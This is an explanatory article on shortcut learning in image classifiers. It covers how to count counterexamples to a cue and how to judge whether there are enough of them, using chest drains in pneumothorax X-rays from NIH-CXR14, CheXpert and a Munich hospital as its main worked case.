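# Shortcuts in real image classifiers and whether their training data contained counterexamples

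## What a shortcut is and what counts as a counterexample

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a category, such as cow or not cow, collapsed or healthy lung, malignant or benign mole. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and nobody writes their rules by hand. A developer collects images, people give each one a label (its correct category), and a training procedure gradually adjusts the network's internal numbers so that its outputs match the labels more often. The developer usually sets aside some images at random before training. These held-out data come from the same source as the training data, and performance on them shows whether the network learned something that carries over to new images or only memorised the old ones.

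This procedure can pick up any feature of the picture that helps the outputs match the labels, whether or not it has to do with the animal or the disease. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. The network learned to go by position. It did very well on held-out images with the shapes in the same places, but did no better than random guessing when position no longer predicted the label.

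A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data because some feature, called the cue, accompanies the class there, and that fails where the cue does not accompany the class. In medical images, the cue may be a chest drain, an example from *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a toolkit for detecting shortcuts, or a ruler beside a mole, which *Ensuring medical AI safety* mentions. Much of the literature, including the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), calls the link between cue and class a "spurious correlation."

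Whether a network adopts a cue depends both on how reliably the cue indicates the label and on how easily the network can extract it from the image. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these predictivity and availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. In one experiment, they drew a circle and a square in each image and let the colour of each indicate the class. When the circle was larger, a standard image network relied too heavily on the circle's colour, even though the square's colour was more reliable. They suggest that this may be why networks sometimes favour a big background over a small animal. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the true label rose, so the two properties are also linked. Counting the examples that contradict a shortcut is therefore informative, but the count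 alone can't predict whether a network will take the shortcut.

### The four-cell table

Suppose a developer has 1,000 photographs, half of which show a cow, and someone has noted whether each one shows grass.

| | Grass | No grass |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 450 | 50 |
| No cow | 20 | 480 |

The rule "grass means cow" gives the right answer for 930 of the 1,000 images. The other 70 are conflicting examples, also called minority examples or counterexamples, on which the cue points to the wrong class. Of these, 50 show the class without the cue, such as a cow on a beach, and 20 show the cue without the class, such as an empty meadow.

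The table's layout follows *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), which sorted training data into one group for each combination of label and cue. The same reasoning applies when more classes or cues give the table more than four cells.

Cows off grass reveal the cases the grass rule misses, while grass without cows reveals its false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a classifier identifies, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly rules out; *Blood proteomics for quantitative biomarkers of cellular therapies* gives the same definitions for medical tests. The grass rule has a sensitivity of 90% (450 of 500 cows) and a specificity of 96% (480 of 500 photographs without one). If a test set contains no cows off grass, the same rule scores a sensitivity of 100%. If the test set has no empty meadows,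 the rule produces no false alarms. Both errors occur in practice. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that failed to recognise a cow on a beach, and one that captioned a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep. In a hospital, the first kind of error means overlooking a patient, and the second means sending a healthy person for treatment or further tests.

Most classifiers return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a yes. Sensitivity and specificity both depend on that choice, so diagnostic studies plot them at every possible threshold, as *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* explains. The area under the resulting curve, the AUC, summarizes the plot in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, as *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic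 biomarkers* explains. The AUC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

The grass rule can be scored this way too. In a random pair of photographs, one with a cow and one without, the probability that only the cow photograph has grass is 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.864, and the rule then ranks the pair correctly. With probability 0.132 both have grass or neither does, and a tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore 0.864 + 0.066 = 0.93, which is high for a rule that ignores cows. On the 70 conflicting examples alone the AUC is 0, because every cow scores below every non-cow. Held-out data contain roughly the same small proportion of conflicting examples as the training data, so the overall AUC stays high there as well. The remedy is stratified evaluation, which measures performance separately for images with and without the cue.

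### Three degrees of correlation

Correlation between cue and class is incomplete when both conflicting cells contain examples, as in the invented table. A real case is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers use to study whether a hair-colour classifier relies on gender. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives these shares:

| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 14% | 1% |
| Not blond | 44% | 41% |

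In CelebA, "blond" can be treated as the class and "woman" as the cue. The cue-without-class cell (women who are not blond) is then the largest in the table, while the class-without-cue cell (blond men) has only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, by Sagawa and colleagues' count. A single summary number can hide this difference. *Causal Effect Regularization* (2023) measures the strength of a correlation as the share of examples on which label and cue agree, which is 93% for the cows and only 55% for CelebA. By that measure the correlation in CelebA looks weak, yet a standard network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on it reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on its worst group. The likely reason is the scarcity of blond men, since "not blond" is the right answer for about 41 in 42 men. Class imbalance may also explain some of the gap, because blond people make up only 15% of the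 data. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists CelebA as having both class imbalance and a spurious correlation. Whichever explanation is right, the two cells where label and cue conflict need separate counts.

Even when every cell is filled, a network may keep using the shortcut, and its developers may not notice. Sagawa and colleagues also built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Of its 4,795 training images, 56 show waterbirds on land. Their standard network classified every training image correctly, including those in the rarest group. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. It had fitted the conflicting training examples individually while still relying on the background. Training accuracy would not have revealed this, so a developer who wants to detect a shortcut by measuring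 accuracy needs conflicting examples that were held out of training.

In a one-sided correlation exactly one conflicting cell is empty. Here the empty meadows are missing:

| | Grass | No grass |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 450 | 50 |
| No cow | 0 | 500 |

The 50 cows off grass rule out the simplest shortcut, because a network that relies only on grass gets them wrong. But the rule "a cow shape or grass means cow" fits all 1,000 photographs, and it will wrongly report a cow in an empty meadow. If the data instead included empty meadows but every cow stood on grass, the rule "a cow shape on grass means cow" would fit every photograph and still miss a cow on a beach. A shortcut can therefore fit a dataset with thousands of conflicting examples of one kind and fail on examples of the other kind.

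When both conflicting cells are empty, the correlation is complete, the term that Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use:

| | Grass | No grass |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 500 | 0 |
| No cow | 0 | 500 |

Training labels alone cannot separate cue from class in such data. If the developer replaced the cow labels with labels for grass, the new list would be identical to the old one. A network trained on either list receives the same information, so the labels cannot determine whether it learns "cow" or "grass". That depends on other things, such as which feature is easier to extract. Held-out images from the same source also lack counterexamples. Adding more photographs of the same kind does not help, but a single labelled photograph of a cow in a desert would separate the two rules, as Lee and colleagues point out for a similar example with cows and camels.

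Lee and colleagues also tested existing remedies on training data with no counterexamples. They joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles, so that every zero came with a car and every one with a truck, and then tested on mixed pairs. Standard training and two methods designed to protect rare groups all did no better than random guessing, which would score 50%. This is to be expected, because those two methods give more weight to conflicting examples, and here there were none. The images were artificial, but benchmark datasets can also lack some combinations entirely. Yang and colleagues compared 12 datasets, and one of them, with 62,657 training photographs, 60 classes and six contexts, had no images for at least one combination of class and context.

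### Demonstrations, research models and products

Many famous shortcuts come from classifiers that nobody deployed. The best known may be the one that told wolves from huskies by the snow. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes how the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier by hand-picking 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed ten test predictions to 27 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning. The ten included one wolf without snow and one husky with snow, and the classifier had got both wrong. Only 12 students named snow or the background as something the classifier might be using, and 10 trusted the classifier. After the researchers added an explanation of each prediction, 25 named snow or the background. This constructed demonstration shows that a classifier can learn such a rule, and that people can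 miss the rule even when shown a conflicting example of each kind. It doesn't show how often real collections of wolf photographs have this flaw. The same caution applies to the counts in Waterbirds, because its creators decided how many birds to put on each background.

A research model trained on real data is stronger evidence because the cue got into the images through the ordinary work of a hospital or a wildlife survey, so the cell counts reflect what occurred in practice. But finding a shortcut in a university group's own model doesn't show that the tools doctors use have one.

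Marketed products are a separate population. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,357 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by 5 December 2025, including 1,059 in radiology. Only three of the 1,357 had a study that measured outcomes for patients, such as deaths or readmissions. The published evidence on these products is thin, but that doesn't imply that they rely on shortcuts.

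### What to ask of each case

For any documented shortcut, four questions determine whether the training data could have given it away:

1. Did the data contain conflicting examples, and of which kind?
2. Had anyone labelled the cue, so that a person could find those examples?
3. Were there enough of them to show a difference in performance?
4. Did anyone look?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the next. A hospital archive may hold hundreds of conflicting X-rays that no one can identify because the labels record only the disease, not the cue. Another dataset may have cue labels but only six conflicting images, too few to tell a real drop in accuracy from chance. Even when a dataset has cue labels and enough conflicting images, the developers sometimes report only a single AUC for the whole test set.

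For commercial products there is often a fifth answer, which is that nobody outside the company can tell because the data are closed. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 612 devices, 88.6% of those it examined, had no testing or validation data available online. Public information is also limited in Europe. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* noted in May 2026 that the European Union's public register of medical devices was still not filled. Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, reviewed the public documents for 14 radiology products certified for sale in the EU. The documents gave at least partial information on where the training data were from for five products, and on how many samples each class had for five. Even a full count per class supplies only the row totals of the four-cell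 table, such as the number of cows, and doesn't show how many of them stood on grass.

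## How to count counterexamples and judge whether there are enough

Suppose a developer already suspects that a classifier relies on a particular cue, such as the chest drain in X-rays of patients with a pneumothorax. In a pneumothorax, air leaks between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. A chest drain is a tube that lets the air out. Doctors usually insert it after the diagnosis, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show the tube as well as the disease, and a classifier can score well by responding to the tube.

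The developer checks the training data for counterexamples to the rule "drain means pneumothorax" by drawing a sample of images, labelling whether each one shows a drain, and filling in the four-cell table. They then work out how far chance and labelling mistakes could have shifted the counts. Comparing the classifier's performance on held-out images with and without drains makes sense only after these steps.

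### Drawing the sample

The sample should come from the training data, because those are the images the network learned from. A test set can have quite different proportions. NIH-CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, has a fixed split into training and test images. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) lists a pneumothorax label for 3.1% of the images used for training and 10.4% of the test images. The paper separates images with and without a drain only for the test set, so its counts don't show how many conflicting examples were available in training.

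Each class needs its own sample. Only about 3.1% of the training images show pneumothorax, so a random draw of 300 would contain about nine of them, too few to say much about that class. Drawing 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 without is better. Drawing patients first and then taking one image from each also helps. NIH-CXR14 has 3.6 images per patient on average, and two X-rays of the same patient on consecutive days will often both show the drain, so 300 images from 80 patients carry less information than 300 images from 300 patients.

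### Labelling the cue

The most direct method is for people to look at the images. They may not need medical training if the cue is easy to see. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023), two team members without a medical background studied guidelines on chest tubes, then independently labelled 3,709 pneumothorax images from NIH-CXR14. They could mark each image as certain, uncertain or invalid. The team kept the 3,543 images on which both were certain and released the labels as part of the NEATX dataset.

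Dropping the other 166 images, 4.5% of the total, can't move the share of drain-free images by more than 4.5 percentage points. A shift that large is harmless if a third of the images lack a drain but a serious problem if only 1% do, particularly since the doubtful images probably include the faintest drains.

The same two people also labelled tubes in PadChest, a Spanish collection whose own tube labels come from radiology reports. Physicians had read a minority of those reports, and a program had processed the rest. Cheplygina and colleagues compared the two sets of labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.72 for chest drains and 0.91 for tracheostomy tubes, which enter through the neck. A kappa of 0.72 doesn't show which labels were wrong, because a radiologist can leave a plainly visible drain out of a report.

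*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) used a similar method on CheXpert, another large public collection. Two data science students labelled images independently, discussed their disagreements, and discarded any image they could not agree on. They continued until they had 300 pneumothorax images with a drain. This is a sensible way to build a test set, but it gives the share of images with drains only if the labellers also record how many images they looked at.

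Both efforts covered only images with pneumothorax, so they can fill one row of the four-cell table, including the class-without-cue cell, but not the other. Researchers have mostly used automatic detectors to search the more than 100,000 NIH images for drains in patients without a pneumothorax.

Cheplygina and colleagues trained several detectors on their labels and tested them against the labels of a board-certified radiologist. The best design reached an AUC of 0.93 on one part of the radiologist's labels and 0.90 on the other. A different standard network trained on the same images reached only 0.62 on both. Good training labels therefore don't guarantee a good detector. These figures all come from images with pneumothorax.

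In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) trained a drain detector on NEATX and ran it on the NIH images without pneumothorax, but they gave no error rate for that group. Pedersen and colleagues reused these labels and later inspected five images by eye. Three were labelled "no drain" but showed a small drain near an upper corner. This shows that the detector misses real drains, but five images from an exploratory look can't establish an error rate. Even if they were a random draw, the 95% interval would run from about 15% to 95%. The detector may also produce many false alarms. It flagged 10,494 of the 22,931 test images without pneumothorax, and we can't tell how many of those flags are right without measuring its specificity on such images.

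In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent build another detector from NEATX, with a low threshold of 0.05 so that it would miss few drains. On held-out NEATX images, it had a sensitivity of 100.0% and an accuracy of 97.1%, so all of its errors were false alarms. If half of those images showed a drain, it wrongly flagged nearly 6% of the drain-free ones, for a specificity of about 94%. Zhao and colleagues then applied it to the rest of NIH-CXR14 and to images from other sources, and they acknowledge that nobody verified the resulting labels by hand.

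Radiology reports can also help identify which X-rays show drains. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) worked with radiologists to list terms such as "pigtail catheter" and "thoracostomy tube". They searched for these terms in the reports of MIMIC-CXR, a collection that pairs X-rays with their reports, trained a detector on the matching images, and ran it on NIH-CXR14. Errors can arise when a report omits a drain and when the detector is applied to images from a different hospital. Murali and colleagues gave no error rate, but they found that a pneumothorax classifier's results with and without drains closely matched earlier results based on a radiologist's labels. This gives some reassurance about the drain labels on images with pneumothorax, but not on images without it, because the comparison used the same healthy patients both times.

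Another option is to keep only the images on which a detector is confident. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a drain classifier for CheXpert that had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images. They then kept only images that scored below the 10th percentile or above the 90th percentile of their validation scores. This probably removes many wrong labels, and it suited their goal of building training sets with a chosen correlation. It is a bad way to count, though, because the cut-offs discard roughly four images in five and determine how many are counted as having a drain and how many as having none. They are also most likely to discard images with small or faint drains, which are real conflicting examples when the patient has no pneumothorax.

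### What a small or empty cell means

Suppose the developer checks 300 randomly drawn images with pneumothorax and every one shows a drain. The class-without-cue cell is empty in the sample but may not be in the full data. If a share *p* of the class lacks a drain, the probability that all 300 images show one is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% for *p* = 1%. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper 95% confidence bound of 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same bound, 1%, and is easier to remember.

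In a class of 50,000 images, a bound of 1% still allows about 500 counterexamples, which could be plenty to expose a shortcut if someone found them. With only nine pneumothorax images in the sample, all with drains, the same calculation gives a bound of 28%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 images with no counterexamples.

A sample can therefore show that conflicting examples are rare, but not that there are none. When the class is small, it is better to examine every image in it. Pedersen and colleagues' training set has only 2,163 images with pneumothorax, fewer images than the two NEATX annotators labelled.

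Small counts above zero are also imprecise. Three conflicting examples among 300 suggest a share of 1%, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 2.9%. In a class of 50,000 images, that is between about 100 and 1,450 conflicting examples. These calculations all assume that the labels are right.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Detector errors matter most when the cue is rare, which is typical of the cue-without-class cell. Take 10,000 images without pneumothorax, of which 2% really show a drain, and a detector with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. These are invented figures, but they are reasonable for a decent detector:

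| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| No drain | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 660 | 9,340 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 660 images, but only 170 of them show a drain. Counting every flag as a conflicting example would give more than three times the true number. Better sensitivity doesn't fix this. If half of the test images for Zhao and colleagues' detector showed drains, its sensitivity would be about 100% and its specificity about 94%. A detector with those rates would flag all 200 images with drains and nearly 600 without.

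If the error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true share. The flagged share *q* consists of true detections and false alarms:

*q* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.066 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.016 / 0.80 = 2%, as it should be.

The result depends heavily on the specificity. If the developer assumed a specificity of 0.94 instead of 0.95, the same 660 flags would imply 76 drains. At 0.96 they would imply 321, and at 0.934 none, because false alarms alone would account for every flag. A specificity of 0.95 measured on 300 drain-free images has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so these flags would be compatible with an empty cell. Measuring the specificity on the wrong group can add further error, since a figure from images with pneumothorax,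 like those in NEATX, may not hold for images without one.

The correction is therefore of little use for a rare cue unless someone has measured the specificity very precisely. A detector is more useful for choosing which images to check by hand. A person would find 170 drains by checking the 660 flagged images, but would need to check about 8,500 images at random to find as many. Checking a random sample of the unflagged images then gives a rough estimate of how many drains the detector missed.

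Uncorrected labels also hide shortcuts. For example, a pneumothorax classifier might raise a false alarm on 40% of the images with a drain and 10% of those without. The false-alarm rate would then be 18% among the 660 flagged images, most of which have no drain, and 10% among the unflagged ones. The gap of 30 percentage points would look like a gap of 8, which a developer could easily dismiss.

### Comparing performance on held-out images

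A classifier can be highly accurate on the conflicting training examples and still use the shortcut, as the Waterbirds network did. A large network has enough adjustable numbers to memorise those examples, for instance by fitting a detail that occurs in only one image.

In another example, Murali and colleagues trained a network to tell cows from birds on photographs in which the background matched the animal 90% of the time, with cows on grass and birds on water. Its training accuracy was 97.2%. A rule that used only the background would have scored 90%, so the network must have correctly classified at least 72% of the training images with mismatched backgrounds. On new photographs with the backgrounds swapped, it scored 59.9%.

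Only part of that drop is due to the background. When Murali and colleagues trained on equal numbers of each combination, training accuracy was 99.1%, but accuracy on the swapped photographs was only 80.2%. The difference between 59.9% and 80.2% is a better measure of how much the correlation lowered accuracy than the difference between training and test accuracy. The dataset was built as a demonstration, but the problem with training accuracy applies to hospital data too.

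In a hospital archive, the held-out conflicting examples should also come from patients the network has never seen. If an archive has only 25 conflicting examples and the developer holds out the usual 20% of the data, about five are left for testing. The developer can instead train five networks, each with a different fifth of the patients held out, so that every conflicting example serves once as a test case. The result then applies to the training method rather than to any single network.

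Whether five or 25 examples are enough depends on the size of the effect. For an AUC, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives an approximate standard error, the typical distance between the measured value and the true one due to chance. With an AUC of *A*, *P* positives and *N* negatives, it is:

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*P* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*N* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*P* × *N*)

*Q*₁ = *A* / (2 − *A*) approximates the probability that two random positives both score above one random negative. *Q*₂ = 2*A*² / (1 + *A*) approximates the probability that one random positive scores above two random negatives.

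Images of pneumothorax without a drain may be scarce while negatives are plentiful. The formula then shrinks to roughly SE² = (*Q*₂ − *A*²) / *P*, and the number of positives decides the precision. For an AUC of 0.77, *Q*₂ − *A*² is 0.077:

| Positives in the subgroup | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.53 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.65 to 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.72 to 0.82 |

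Five positives are barely enough to tell a useful classifier from random guessing, but twenty are enough to reveal a large gap. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a classifier scored 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without. With 20 positives in each group, that gap of 0.17 would have a standard error of about 0.07, so it would stand out from chance. With only five drain-free positives, the standard error would be 0.13, and the same gap could not be distinguished from chance.

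Detecting smaller gaps takes far more images. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.82 and 0.77 requires about 450 positives in each group. Pedersen and colleagues had far fewer when they compared two makes of X-ray machine in PadChest, because one machine's test images included only four with pneumothorax. Their classifier's AUC was 0.85 on that machine and 0.80 on the other, but with four positives the standard error is about 0.12, so the difference can't be distinguished from chance.

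The comparison also has to include both kinds of conflicting example. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues tested 300 pneumothorax images with drains and 300 without, each set against X-rays with neither pneumothorax nor a drain. This can reveal a classifier that misses pneumothorax when there is no drain, but not one that recognises pneumothorax well and also labels any X-ray with a drain as pneumothorax, because none of the negatives has a drain.

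Kina and Petersen avoided this with a test set of 100 images, 25 in each of the four cells. They measured the AUC on the conflicting examples alone, comparing pneumothorax without a drain against drains without pneumothorax. A network with standard training, on data built so that the drain usually matched the label, scored 0.23. The standard error at that sample size is about 0.07, so 0.23 is far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. A few dozen well-chosen images can be enough to show that a classifier relies heavily on a cue.

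A clear gap between images with and without the cue doesn't prove that the classifier uses a shortcut. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, point out that the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, patients with a drain may have had larger collapses, which would be easier to see even if the classifier ignored the drain. If someone has recorded the size of each collapse, the developer can compare images with collapses of similar size. Weng and colleagues instead used an image generator to remove or add the cue while changing the rest of the image as little as possible, and measured how much the classifier's confidence changed. This tests the cue more directly, provided the generator hasn't also altered the signs of disease.

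## Chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax can be a narrow rim of air at the top of the chest or a complete collapse of the lung. On an X-ray, radiologists look for the edge of the lung separated from the chest wall. In a tension pneumothorax, an emergency, the trapped air also pushes the heart towards the other side. Doctors can watch a pneumothorax, insert a chest drain or operate (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021, *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*).

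Routine care produces both kinds of counterexample. X-rays show a pneumothorax without a drain when they are taken before treatment or when doctors are only monitoring a small pneumothorax. They show a drain without a pneumothorax when the lung has expanded again but the tube is still in place, or when doctors inserted the tube to remove fluid.

Patients without a drain would benefit most from a classifier, because their doctors may not know about the collapse. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* that an untreated pneumothorax is life-threatening, while a treated one is usually benign. At the Munich hospital that Rueckel and colleagues studied, X-rays showing a pneumothorax waited an average of an hour and a half for a report, although an experienced radiologist needs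 only a minute or two to read one. A classifier could shorten that wait by moving suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. If it relied on drains, it would move up patients who had already been treated and leave untreated patients waiting.

Radiologists also overlook some cases. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, searched 20,000 X-ray studies for collapses that the written report did not mention. They excluded every study in which their software detected a drain, since a drain means that somebody already knows about the collapse. A classifier that needs to see a drain would therefore be useless for this search. Their software picked out 62 studies, and a radiologist confirmed a missed pneumothorax in nine of them.

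### A radiologist reviews the errors

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a public copy of CheXNet, a Stanford research network that learned to recognise 14 findings from real hospital X-rays in the NIH-CXR14 dataset (also called ChestX-ray14). Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked through the network's false alarms and misses without a list of cues to check. Many of the missed pneumothoraces (collapsed lungs) had no chest drain.

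She then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set by whether they showed a drain, and 80% did. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, close to CheXNet's published figure. It was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. This means the network ranked a random X-ray of a drained pneumothorax below a random X-ray without pneumothorax about 6% of the time, and an undrained one about 23% of the time.

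Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also report the positive predictive value, the share of positive calls that are correct. It was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. This difference is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems, because the value also depends on how many positives a group contains. Drains were labeled only on images with pneumothorax, so both groups presumably included the same false positives. If the network had detected drained and undrained cases equally often, with four times as many drained cases and a value of 0.90 for them, the value for undrained cases would have been only about 0.69. Most of the difference would appear without any shortcut. The AUC doesn't depend on the number of positives, so the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is better evidence.

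### The four-cell table for NIH-CXR14

The most complete drain counts for NIH-CXR14 come from Pedersen and colleagues, who give all four cells for the official test set:

| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,692 | 973 |
| No pneumothorax | 10,494 | 12,437 |

Many images show a pneumothorax without a drain or a drain without a pneumothorax, so the correlation is incomplete. By these counts, 63% of the pneumothorax images show a drain, compared with Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' figure of 80%.

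The two percentages describe different sets of images. Cheplygina and colleagues count 1,592 images labelled by the radiologist, whereas the official test set has 2,665 images with pneumothorax. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, who received some of her labels, say the images are in "the original test set". If all 1,592 are in the official test set and 80% of them show a drain, they contain about 1,274 drains. That leaves 418 drains for the other 1,073 images, or 39%. Both percentages can be right only if drains are much more common in the radiologist's images than in the rest.

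The labels may differ too. Pedersen and colleagues took their drain labels for pneumothorax images from NEATX, but NEATX leaves out the images that the radiologist had labelled, and they name no other source of labels for those images. If a detector supplied those labels and missed faint drains, the share would be too low.

The AUCs give another way to check the share of positives with drains. When two groups of positives are compared with the same negatives, the overall AUC is the average of the two group AUCs, weighted by group size. If 80% of positives had drains, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' figures would give an overall AUC of 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, but they report 0.87. An overall AUC of 0.87 implies that about 59% had drains, or between 53% and 65% allowing for rounding, which fits 63% better than 80%.

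Graf and colleagues' data support the higher figure. They used 1,962 NIH images whose pneumothorax labels radiologists had checked, and 156 of the 195 positives (80%) had a drain. Their results for CheXNet, 0.914 with drains and 0.816 without, average to 0.894 with those weights, close to the 0.895 they report overall. The checked labels may partly explain the higher share, because the original labels came from a program that searched radiology reports, and images it wrongly labelled "pneumothorax" would often have no drain. The true share for the official test set remains uncertain, but at either percentage the set contains more than 500 pneumothoraces without drains.

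The training data matter more for this question, but the table has no figures for them yet. The official split puts 2,637 pneumothorax images outside the test set, which Pedersen and colleagues divide into 2,163 for training and 474 for validation. If the radiologist's images are all test images, the two NEATX annotators labelled nearly all of these 2,637. PURRlab's *NEATX* release includes a file with a label for each image, but neither its description nor the accompanying paper gives the number of drains. Matching the file to the official split would give the count. If the training images resemble the test images, about 530 to 960 of them show a pneumothorax without a drain.

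The bottom row of the table is less reliable because its drain labels come from Sourget and colleagues' detector. If those labels were correct, the rule "drain means pneumothorax" would find 63% of the cases and correctly rule out pneumothorax in only 54% of the other images, for an AUC of 0.59. It is hard to see why a network would come to depend on such a weak cue, so many of the detector's flags are probably false alarms.

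### The same gap in CheXpert

One network and one dataset could be a special case. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues therefore trained new networks on CheXpert, which comes from a different hospital. They drew training sets of four sizes, each half pneumothorax and half other X-rays, and repeated the draw three times. On their CheXpert test images, the average AUCs were:

| Training images | Pneumothorax with drain | Pneumothorax without drain |
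|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 8,000 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 16,000 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 24,000 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Training on six times as much data improved the scores both with and without drains but narrowed the gap only from 0.10 to 0.08, as one would expect if the extra images had the same mix of drained and undrained patients. On the NIH images with the radiologist's labels, the networks trained on 24,000 CheXpert images scored 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without. The gap was larger at this new hospital, at 0.15, and the networks did worse overall.

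Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues labelled drains only for testing, so nobody knows how many counterexamples their training sets contained. Their results show that the problem isn't limited to NIH-CXR14 or to one radiologist's labels.

A network that Graf and colleagues trained on 25,173 private X-rays showed no gap. On the 195 NIH pneumothoraces, it scored 0.941 both with and without drains. The private collection included 6,597 images with pneumothorax and 5,742 with a chest tube, but Graf and colleagues don't report how many had both. Another program also cropped each image to the lung region before the network processed it. The data, the cropping or chance could explain the equal scores. The test included only 39 undrained cases, so a true gap of 0.05 could easily fail to show up.

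### Drains and the size of the collapse

The Munich group's data can be used to test Weng and colleagues' objection that drained patients may have larger collapses. For *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent*, Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues collected 6,434 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, 1,652 of which showed pneumothorax. They had each image annotated for drains and for the size and side of the collapse. Patients X-rayed lying down are often critically ill, so drains are common.

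CheXNet and a second algorithm, both trained on public datasets with labels from radiology reports, were tested on X-rays with and without chest drains. CheXNet's AUC for a pneumothorax on one side was 0.765. Neither algorithm could distinguish undrained pneumothoraces from drained controls. When large drained pneumothoraces were compared with undrained controls, CheXNet's AUC was 0.875.

The later study by Rueckel and colleagues used half of a similar set of images for testing and gives all four cells. Here people, not a detector, labelled the drains:

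| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 581 | 179 |
| No pneumothorax | 293 | 2,009 |

These counts come from test images, but they show what a hospital archive contains. Many images show a collapsed lung without a drain, and many show a drain without a collapsed lung, yet the drain is still a strong cue. Among patients with a pneumothorax on one side, 75% have a drain, compared with 13% of controls. A rule that ignored the lung and looked only for a drain would score an AUC of 0.81. The algorithms trained only on public data without outlines of the collapse did worse on these patients, reaching at most 0.778.

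The counts also make the size explanation unlikely here. Among patients with a pneumothorax on one side, 75% had a drain when the gap between lung and chest wall was under 1 cm, 78% when it was 1 to 2 cm, and 72% when it was over 2 cm. Drained patients did not have noticeably larger collapses, perhaps because many of the X-rays were taken after the drain had started to work.

The Munich controls also cast doubt on the bottom row of the NIH table. Only 12.7% of them had a drain, although drains should be more common in patients lying down than in the mixture of patients in NIH-CXR14. The detector found drains in 46% of the NIH test images without pneumothorax. If the true share were 12.7%, the number of images with a drain but no pneumothorax would fall from 10,494 to about 2,900, which is still large. The two hospitals are only roughly comparable, and the NIH test set may contain unusually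 sick patients, but the comparison suggests that most of these detections are false alarms.

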